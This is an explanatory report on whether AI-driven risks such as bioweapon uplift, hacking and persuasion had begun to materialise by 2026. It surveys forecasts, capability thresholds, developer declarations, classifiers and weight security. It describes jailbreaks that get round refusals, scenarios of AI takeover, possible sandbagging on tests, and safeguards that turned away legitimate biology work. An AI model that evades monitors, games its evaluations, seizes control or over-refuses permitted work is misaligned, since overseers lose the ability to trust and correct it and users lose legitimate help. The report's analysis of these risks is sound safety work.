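# Which AI-driven societal challenges have begun to arrive: the evidence from 2024 to 2026

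## What it means for a challenge to have arrived

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, and people who study its direction have listed problems it may bring to society. These include new biological weapons, mass hacking, the manipulation of public opinion, and the better-known worry that AI systems might act against the people who run them. Between 2024 and 2026, companies, academics and governments published much evidence on whether any of these problems had begun. Much of it is hard to interpret, because the same problem can look present or absent depending on what one counts.

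Biological weapons show why it is hard to say when a challenge has arrived. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had designed these for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use weapons of mass destruction. Someone who treats a developer's warning as enough might date the challenge's arrival to that month, but there is no public record of anyone building such a weapon with a model's help, so by that measure it has not arrived. The warning was also tentative. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed the protections, but applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out.

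### The intelligence explosion and the grand challenges

The fear that many such problems will arrive close together rests on the expectation of an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI does AI research and so speeds up its own improvement, and then technology in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base their case for one on growth rates. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold, so the world can run about 25 times as many AI "researchers" each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, which they expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner, total research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

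MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a 600-fold rise in research effort over ten years would fit a century of technological progress into the decade. Their cautious scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not speed up work on its own software, yet it still yields a rise of about ten million-fold. A feedback loop in software could push the rise far higher if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. They put the chance of such a loop at roughly even. Because research also needs laboratories, equipment and waiting time, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which the cautious scenario still far exceeds. That allowance is a guess, though, and a reader who thinks experiments are the main bottleneck in most fields could reasonably disagree.

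Faster change would matter more because people and institutions would not keep pace with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

They define *grand challenges* as "developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life". Their list includes takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests), highly destructive technologies such as engineered pathogens and drone swarms, the concentration of power in a few hands, and ways for a regime to lock in its values for good. It also includes the legal and moral standing of AI systems, claims on resources in space, and competition that rewards whoever takes the most risks. They use "epistemic disruption" for AI's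 effects on how well a society reasons, for instance through extremely persuasive systems. They also list abundance, an opportunity that people could squander, and unknown unknowns.

Evidence from 2024 to 2026 bears on only part of this list, mainly biological weapons and persuasion. The list has no separate heading for hacking. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss cyberwarfare as one way to seize an automated army, although AI companies treat hacking as a leading danger in its own right. The automation of AI research is also missing, because MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it as the cause of the challenges. Several writers have proposed an order in which the challenges would come. Testing such an order requires a rule for deciding when a challenge has arrived.

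### Four stages of arrival

There is no agreed scale for how far a challenge has arrived. The four stages below are a provisional way to sort the evidence, and neither MacAskill and Moorhouse nor the AI companies use them.

- *Shown in tests*: someone demonstrates under controlled conditions that an AI system can do the thing, or can help a person do it.
- *Used in the world*: people do it outside a test, for their own ends, or an AI system does it where it was not supposed to.
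- *Measurable harm*: an observer can put a figure on the damage and trace at least part of it to AI.
- *Institutions changing what they do*: companies, courts or governments alter their rules, spending or habits in response.

Email spam, a much older nuisance, has been through all four. In *On the Junk Mail Problem* (1975), Postel pointed out that a computer on the ARPA network, the forerunner of the internet, could not refuse selected messages, so a faulty machine elsewhere could swamp it. He argued this on paper without testing it, and his concern was malfunction rather than advertising. Commercial-scale use began in April 1994, when two American lawyers posted advertisements for help with the US green card lottery across Usenet, a network of discussion groups. Bulk advertisers soon did the same by email.

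The harm from spam became measurable later. A federal court ordered one spammer, Howard Carmack, to pay an internet provider more than $14 million in damages, and by 2014 spam made up about 90 per cent of all email by some estimates. Institutions responded with filters, lawsuits and criminal cases. Carmack, who had sent 825 million messages, was sentenced in 2004 to at least three and a half years and became the first spammer in the United States to go to prison.

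Postel's note came nearly twenty years before the green card advertisements, so we may learn little from a demonstration about when use will follow. The stages also don't have to come in the order listed. With AI, companies have changed their practices because of test results alone. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), accepts that a company may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". Safeguards that work keep the harm from occurring, so we cannot tell from its absence whether the warning was mistaken or people heeded it in time.

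The stages also leave out scale. A single break-in and ten thousand break-ins both count as use, so the number of incidents matters more than the label.

### How a capability threshold works

Most of the formal warnings from AI companies rely on a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that a developer names in advance and at which stronger safeguards become due. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the original idea, which he worked out in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A company would state publicly that training a model with ability X is unsafe unless safeguards Y are in place. It would then hurry to build the safeguards because falling short would be embarrassing. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies and nine of them used thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*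 (2025). The dangers that came up most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

OpenAI first identifies a way a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a danger must also meet several other conditions, including that tests can measure the ability behind it and that people could not already cause the harm with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI leaves persuasion out of its framework because it does not fit these criteria, and handles it through other policies, whereas Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation. A company may therefore say nothing about a danger because the danger falls outside its definitions.

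OpenAI describes two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat without ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model that automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets would be High. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about and haven't fixed) in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

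OpenAI then runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that should raise an alarm. It can follow these with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. Because no single score is decisive, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development.

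OpenAI treats the result of any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since somebody may later find a better way of using it. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. As models approach a threshold, a developer may be unable to confirm or rule out that they have crossed it, and companies in that position have tended to add the safeguards.

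In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests backed by expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. On the four-stage scale, this is evidence from tests, followed directly by a change in an institution, but it is not evidence of attacks or damage.

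The procedure has become harder to apply as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic concedes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers across the industry provide a strong argument that their systems are safe, instead of relying on fixed safety levels. This is probably more realistic, but it gives outsiders less to check, because competent people can disagree about the strength of an argument in a way they cannot about a test score.

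California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices line up with both.

### The kinds of evidence

Developers are the ones who declare that a model has reached a threshold, or may have. They are best placed to know, because they have the model before anyone else does and can test it with its refusals removed. But they are also judging themselves. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic offered this as one justification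 for rewriting the policy, and they observe that the new version still relies largely on self-reporting. Developers might also be drawn to declare a threshold reached, since a dangerous ability is also an impressive one, so it is not clear which way the bias runs overall.

Controlled trials depend less on anyone's judgement. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI model, or to read arguments from a model or from some other source, and compare the results. In the first kind of trial, the difference is called *uplift*, which is how much better people do with the model than with other resources such as a web search. Controlled trials separate the contribution of AI from what people could have done anyway more cleanly than any other method. However, they are less realistic because volunteers attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and a trial can take so long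 that developers have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

AI companies and security teams publish counts of the vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) that their systems have found. The software's maintainers can reproduce each one, so the individual findings are about as solid as evidence in this field gets. The totals are weaker evidence, because they rise with spending on searches and can mix trivial bugs with serious ones.

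Incident reports, in which a victim, a security firm or an AI developer describes a break-in, are the most direct evidence that AI is being used in real attacks. They are a poor guide to how common such attacks are, because many victims never notice an intrusion or choose not to disclose it, and investigators who see only the damage may have to guess how much of the work AI did.

An AI company sees more of this when the attacker used the company's own model. In takedown reports, AI companies and social media platforms describe accounts they have banned, for example for running an *influence operation*, an organised and disguised effort to sway public opinion. The AI company can often read what the operators asked the model to do, which hardly any outside investigator can. But it learns only about the operators it caught on its own service. If a group runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters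 anyone can download, on its own machines, the developer can't see what the group asked the model to do.

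## The orders of arrival that were predicted

These kinds of evidence can test a prediction about which challenges come first, if the prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong. At least six such predictions exist, most from 2023 to 2025. They are hard to compare because some rank what AI systems will be able to do and others rank what will happen to society. Several also depend on the arrival of *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

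### What can wait for superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they think four grand challenges could arrive before a superintelligence able and willing to help with them: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power, and epistemic disruption. They are responding to the objection that only misalignment needs preparation now, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other challenges irrelevant, while an aligned one could deal with them for us. They reply that this reasoning works only for challenges that arrive after such a helpful superintelligence.

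They expect nanotechnology, which would build machines and materials atom by atom, to come late, along with technology for reshaping people's preferences. They give little argument for this timing. The chance to influence space governance and the rights of digital minds may close long before either problem is pressing. For example, they expect countries to make major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

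Within the early group they rank only one pair, expecting people to use AI to seize power before AI systems seize it for themselves. A general or the head of a company already has soldiers, money or authority that an AI acting alone would have to acquire, so a human power grab could succeed with less capable AI. Even a dictator depends on supporters who may desert, but an army and a bureaucracy of machines could obey any order. Nobody could later ask a superintelligence to undo such a power grab, because the people who carried it out would control the superintelligence.

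This argument is about which kind of takeover is easier, and the easier kind may not come first. A misaligned system might make a clumsy attempt long before it could succeed, so the ranking is more plausible for successful takeovers than for attempts. The ranking would be supported if a leader used obedient AI to take or keep control of a country. It would be wrong if AI systems gained lasting control of a country against everyone's wishes before any person had gained such control with AI's help.

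The broader claim is harder to test, since MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that the four challenges could precede superintelligence, and they don't put all four in order. The claim would look mistaken if superintelligence arrived before most of the four, or if nanotechnology came before them.

### Weapons that need software and weapons that need factories

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks eight military technologies that AI could improve. It places bioweapons and cyberattacks in the near term. It places autonomous drones, automated command and control, and faster weapons research in the intermediate term, more than five years away, and advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons in the long term.

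To place a technology in the order of arrival, Martin asks how soon AI will be capable enough to contribute, and whether that would take AI so general that it would be transforming everything else too. Martin also considers whether AI could do the research without scarce data or slow experiments, how long the technology would take to build, and whether anyone with money wants it. A new type of jet aircraft, for example, needs manufacturing and years of development however good the design is. Martin places cyberattacks early because nearly all the work is software. Drones come later because they depend on military procurement, and nanoweapons probably require very general AI and ways around several manufacturing barriers.

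Bioweapons fit this reasoning less well. Martin puts them early because models trained on biological data could help with design, and because what people mainly lack today is expertise, which a model could supply. But somebody would still have to make the agent in a laboratory, and biology involves many slow experiments, which Martin counts as a barrier elsewhere in the ranking.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism does, because AI is improving especially fast at coding, hackers need no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. The last reason may be the strongest, because it would hold even if models became equally good at both. Alexander also thinks this order would be good for biosafety. Governments would have to face hard questions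 about AI and security when it mastered hacking, so they might already have rules in place by the time it mastered bioweapon production.

Alexander's prediction is about alarm, so the reactions of governments and the public are as relevant to it as test scores. Evidence for it would include governments taking serious action over AI hacking while biological misuse was still mainly a subject for specialists. Developers raising the alarm about biology first would count against it, though less than a real biological attack would.

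Martin's ranking allows AI's effects on hacking and biology to arrive in either order. The ranking would be in doubt if AI-directed drones or automated command changed how countries fight wars before AI made much difference to hacking or biology. Martin says several things could upset it, including a shift in the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. If AI helped defenders more than attackers, the risk of cyberattacks could even fall, and AI might find many software flaws without a matching rise in successful break-ins.

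### The timetable in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed order, in a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The table shows when four abilities appear in the story and when they become formidable.

| Ability | First appears | Becomes formidable |
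|---|---|---|
| AI research | Late 2025: very useful to researchers | March 2027: better than the best human coder. August 2027: better than the best human AI researcher |
| Hacking | Late 2025: good | February 2027: slightly worse than the best humans, but with thousands of copies at work |
| Help with bioweapons | Late 2025: substantial help to terrorists | July 2027: very effective instructions for amateurs, in an outside evaluator's test |
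| Persuasion | October 2027: a newspaper reports alarming test results | November 2027: better than any group of people at company politics |

OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up its own research, and the AI's other abilities are largely by-products. Training a model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker, while its broad knowledge lets it help with biology. By early 2026, the company improves its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it would without AI. The superhuman coder of March 2027 raises the rate to only four times what it would be without AI, because researchers still need computing power for their experiments. By September, 300,000 copies of a stronger model produce a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

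*AI 2027* describes a gap of years between AI's ability to cause harm and the harm itself. OpenBrain's model could give terrorists substantial help in late 2025, yet by the end of 2027 people remember the fears about AI-enabled bioweapons and massive disinformation as false alarms, because neither materialised. In the darker of the two endings, AI systems do carry out a biological attack, but only in 2030. Finding no biological attacks between 2024 and 2026 would therefore be consistent with the scenario.

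The same ending conflicts with MacAskill and Moorhouse on who takes power first. Officials give the AI more and more authority because its advice is so good, and it ends up in control without any person having seized power beforehand.

The AI 2027 authors have since stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI of human-level generality when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median for the superhuman coder to a year and a half later. They also consider the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, since it mostly extends existing trends. Testing the predicted order is therefore fairer than testing the dates. The predicted order would be wrong if people still did most AI research long after models had matched the best hackers, or if models became superhuman persuaders while still mediocre researchers.

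### Whether society changes before AI research is automated

*The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that the main danger is economic change so fast that states could collapse. It relies on the Solow model, a standard account of economic growth, in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Once AI was better than every human expert, its owners could copy it into billions of workers, and capital would become the limit on output. On the common assumption that capital earns a third of national income, doubling labour alone raises output by only about 59 per cent.

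The Foundation for American Innovation adds that even AI below human level could overwhelm existing institutions, which people will need to manage any later risks. In its account, superintelligence would arrive only when this upheaval was well under way. If people mishandled superintelligence, it would probably be because they had failed to adapt to weaker AI.

The economic half of this argument has a gap. An AI better than every expert is also better than AI researchers, so its owner could use the copies to improve AI instead of hiring them out to the rest of the economy. Alexander expects companies to do roughly that. Once AI was speeding up their research, they would release few new models and use their computing power to speed it up further.

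Alexander estimates that about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, which need no new factories. If progress on algorithms became ten times as fast, overall progress would be about five times as fast. After a year or so, there would be "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged".

The usual objection is that research on algorithms also needs computing power for experiments. The *AI 2027* team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with plenty of AI help but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Getting from there to superintelligence in a year would require many small gains to compound, and a survey like this can't show that they would. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026 and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington, but economic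 growth doesn't become explosive until 2028.

The research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper has set these possibilities side by side. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* describes three paths:

- *Silent intelligence explosion*: AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and people suddenly face superintelligence.
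- *Turbocharged economy*: AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth in many industries, while research speeds up but still needs people. The intelligence explosion comes later.
- *Epistemics first*: AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, for better or worse, before it can do very large tasks on its own.

Forethought suggests five factors for working out which changes come first. The first is which technical abilities a change requires and whether there is a short route to them. The second is attention and investment, since people may already be pushing towards a technology or organising against it. The third is how long it takes to finish a product and get people to use it. The fourth is whether the existence of one technology makes it likely that another already exists. The fifth is deliberate effort by technologists and funders who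 prefer one order to another.

Adoption time is especially easy to misjudge. Forethought quotes a writer who made an optimistic case for hypertext, the linked documents that make up the web, in 1991 but thought it would struggle to reach as many readers as serious books do. Some technologies also spread without users choosing them, as spam filters did once email services built them in.

Forethought leans towards expecting changes in how people reason and coordinate to come early, though it is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be. It doubts the silent path because existing systems seem close to being able to drive large changes, and because technology seldom advances in large jumps. People can also adopt a technology quickly once it works well. About a billion people were using chatbots every week some three years after ChatGPT's launch. This is a reasonable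 argument against a world that stays wholly unchanged, but a weaker one against *AI 2027*, where many people use AI while the company keeps its best models to itself.

On the silent path, AI would do most of the research inside AI companies while growth, employment and politics elsewhere carried on much as before. On the turbocharged path, growth would speed up in many industries while people still led the research. Evidence for the epistemics-first path would have to show people or institutions reaching different decisions. A count of users would not be enough, since many of them may only have swapped a search engine for a chatbot. All three predictions could be partly true at once, because these changes build gradually and in parallel.

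Forethought also believes that people can change the order by investing in some technologies and slowing the adoption of others. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous because the world would face superintelligence without tools that could have helped people coordinate, so it would like such tools built early. If they do come first, it may be hard to tell whether they were easier to build or whether people convinced by this argument built them on purpose.

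### Early or late persuasion

The predictions differ most on persuasion. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that AI would probably be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, quotes the same words. Altman gave no reasons, adding only that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. That comparison is about which danger is greater and does not change his earlier prediction about timing.

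In *AI 2027*, by contrast, persuasion is the last of the four abilities to mature. *AI 2027* doesn't assume that even a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and its AI gains influence through ordinary lobbying and office politics, done extremely well. Alexander calls superhuman persuasion a weak prediction and defends it by comparison with sprinting. Usain Bolt is a rare outlier, but if the laws of nature capped running speed near his, many other athletes would be about as fast. Charisma also seems to have a few outliers rather than many people at the same top level, so the best human persuaders are probably nowhere near the limit.

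The comparison is suggestive, but persuasion also depends on the listener. People are harder to persuade when they hold a view firmly or distrust the speaker, so a better speaker may meet resistance quite soon. Martin similarly calls persuasion tools a wild card whose limits might be hard to pass without superintelligence, but still advises AI companies not to train models specifically for persuasion, because persuasion can lead people to act against their own interests without force or payment.

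In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could disrupt public reasoning before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption. They point to the money available for persuasion. They estimate that the world spends perhaps $10 billion a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where advertisers can quickly learn what works. They also think the damage could happen without much persuasion, because people who know that AI can argue well for anything may stop listening to arguments, including good ones.

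Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. To test Altman's prediction, researchers would have to compare a model with the most skilled human persuaders, not ordinary volunteers, under the same conditions and while the model still trailed human experts in much other intellectual work. If models overtook experts in most fields and were still no more persuasive than a good campaigner, Altman would have been wrong, and the late date in *AI 2027* would look about right or even too early. Forethought's epistemics-first path would still be possible, because a system no more persuasive than a newspaper columnist could still change a great deal if a billion people consulted it every week.

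## Developers declare biological thresholds reached

Biological and chemical weapons were the first danger for which AI companies strengthened their safeguards under their threshold policies. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it gives significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections, but warned that models in the near future might. Anthropic might remove the protections from Claude Opus 4 if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

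OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the agent's tests and safeguards, OpenAI treats the agent as High in biology and chemistry. It defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but says it lacks "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. OpenAI used almost the same wording about GPT-5 three weeks later.

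Browsing made the agent harder to assess, because a model that can look up an answer may score well without being able to work it out. OpenAI treats such scores as contaminated. Unless the agent finds things a novice would miss, the scores probably also exaggerate how much the agent would help a novice, who could have searched the web too.

Google DeepMind did not declare a threshold reached, but in August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early-warning alert for help with weapons of this kind. The company sets its alerts below its actual thresholds to give itself time to prepare, so an alert means a model may be getting close.

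### Where the ratings stood in late 2026

OpenAI's best models have since become much more capable, but their biological rating is still High rather than Critical. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, gives GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same biological rating, although it rates both Critical in cybersecurity.

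Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can operate laboratory equipment and make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human help. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of some newer tests that bear on these abilities. In one, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. They asked short, open-ended questions, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and found the model weak at combining known biology into anything new.

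In another test, the company Sequitur Research had the model carry out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, run the instruments and recover from its own mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, so it cannot use this test to say whether a model is Critical.

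Outside opinion mostly supports the rating. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is not confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model scored far above the typical expert on tests of biological knowledge. Compared with earlier models, it did better in some fields and worse in others, with no sudden jump.

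Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model meets CB-1 but not CB-2.

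Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on demanding research problems, and graders gave none of their reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but often mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas.

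Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what score would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of exercise would give warning before somebody finds a way round the model's weaknesses. Anthropic has also changed its policy to include a new version of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026) from August. The revision may well be an improvement, but it makes verdicts from different months harder to compare.

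### The difference between "crossed" and "cannot be ruled out"

Anthropic and OpenAI now make a stronger claim than they did in 2025, when they said they could not be sure their models were safely below the threshold. By late 2026, Anthropic had judged that its model had CB-1 abilities, and OpenAI, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, had "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol meet the High threshold.

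Suppose developers could score a model's dangerous ability from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 60, but their tests were accurate only to within 15 points. A developer could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold once it tested at 45, but could not be sure it had crossed until it tested at 75. More precise tests would narrow this gap. The date of a "cannot rule out" declaration therefore depends on the tests as well as the model, and a developer with less precise tests would have to make one earlier.

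Anthropic's policy in 2025 deliberately required stronger protections if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The declaration for Claude Opus 4 is therefore good evidence that the model was too close to the threshold for Anthropic to rule out with its tests that it had been reached. The declaration is also consistent with the model being of little practical use to a would-be attacker.

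A developer's claim that its model has crossed a biological threshold rests on judgement, because nobody can safely test what would happen if a novice tried to make a weapon with the model's help. Developers instead infer the answer from harmless substitutes and tests of knowledge. They also usually assess the model without its safeguards. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its knowledge scores, and notes that its results so measure the model's ability rather than the help an ordinary user would get. A developer could be right that its model has crossed the threshold even if hardly any attacker could get dangerous help from the version on sale.

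The companies may also be applying a looser standard to the next threshold up. In 2025, Anthropic added protections partly because it doubted that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the earlier threshold. In September 2026 it was somewhat uncertain whether its model fell short of CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. Being somewhat uncertain is not the same as being unable to rule something out, and Anthropic had rewritten its policy in between. Still, anyone who found the earlier rule sensible could reasonably ask how much uncertainty about CB-2 would now require more safeguards.

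### Caution, self-interest and cost

A sceptic might say that companies risked little by making the early declarations, because no experiment can disprove a company's statement that it cannot rule something out, and the warning also suggests that its product is powerful. Companies can also have both commercial and safety motives for restricting a model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with biological restrictions and measures to stop rivals using it for research that might help them train competing models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive contributed to a given restriction.

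However, declaring that a threshold has been reached commits the company, under its own policy, to safeguards that cost money and annoy customers. When somebody asked Fable 5 a biological question that looked risky, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mowshowitz called the range of questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. If Anthropic had wanted only publicity, it could have issued the warning and interfered with far fewer users.

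*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If most of the blocks it removed really were false alarms, Anthropic had been turning away legitimate work for about two months, which makes pure self-promotion a less plausible motive for the rating. But the change also shows that a developer can make its safeguards much lighter without changing the model's rating, so readers can infer little from the rating alone about how strict the safeguards are.

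The argument from cost is weaker when a company declares that it has not reached a threshold, because that verdict saves it money. The verdicts on CB-2 and on OpenAI's Critical level in biology are both of this kind, so they probably need more outside scrutiny than the ones that made headlines in 2025. OpenAI has less to gain from such a verdict than it otherwise would, because its models are already Critical in cybersecurity and so already need protection during development.

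SecureBio, an outside evaluator, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release. It chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model. This kind of testing depends on the developer's cooperation, and three weeks is not long to study a system this capable. Even so, an outsider who finds no sudden jump supports a "not Critical" verdict better than the company could alone.

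### Classifiers, guarded weights and vetted users

Before ASL-3, Anthropic's main defence against misuse was to train its models to refuse dangerous requests. People can often get round this with a *jailbreak*, a way of wording or structuring a request so that the model answers anyway. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and intervene when they detect a narrow class of harmful material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Running them takes a moderate amount of extra computing power.

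Anthropic wants to stop a model from guiding someone through a long series of steps towards a weapon, but it does not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on one question after another, and it pays outsiders who find them. When it learns of a new one, it can generate many similar attacks and use them to train a better classifier.

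Refusals and classifiers can fail separately, so there is good reason to have both. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help people get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the classifiers switched off, an early version refused only about 2 per cent of these requests, whereas earlier models at the same stage had refused all of them. It sometimes substituted a harmless example and carried on, but SecureBio thought the advice could still be useful for a harmful one. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request.

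Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so ordinary users would not have seen this weakness. It would have mattered if someone had defeated the classifiers or if OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer.

Models with the same rating can also have quite different protections. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biological questions, while the best-protected models refused over 90 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99 per cent of the safe questions, so OpenAI seems to have avoided Fable 5's problem with false alarms, perhaps partly by letting more dangerous questions through.

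None of this helps if someone steals the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief can run the model without any classifiers. ASL-3 therefore includes more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only software on an approved list. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this gives the security team time to notice a theft. For illustration, copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days. Anthropic described its actual limits in 2025 as preliminary. It designed the controls mainly against skilled attackers who do not work for a state, so a determined intelligence service might still get through.

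More recently, developers have begun to apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards, through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

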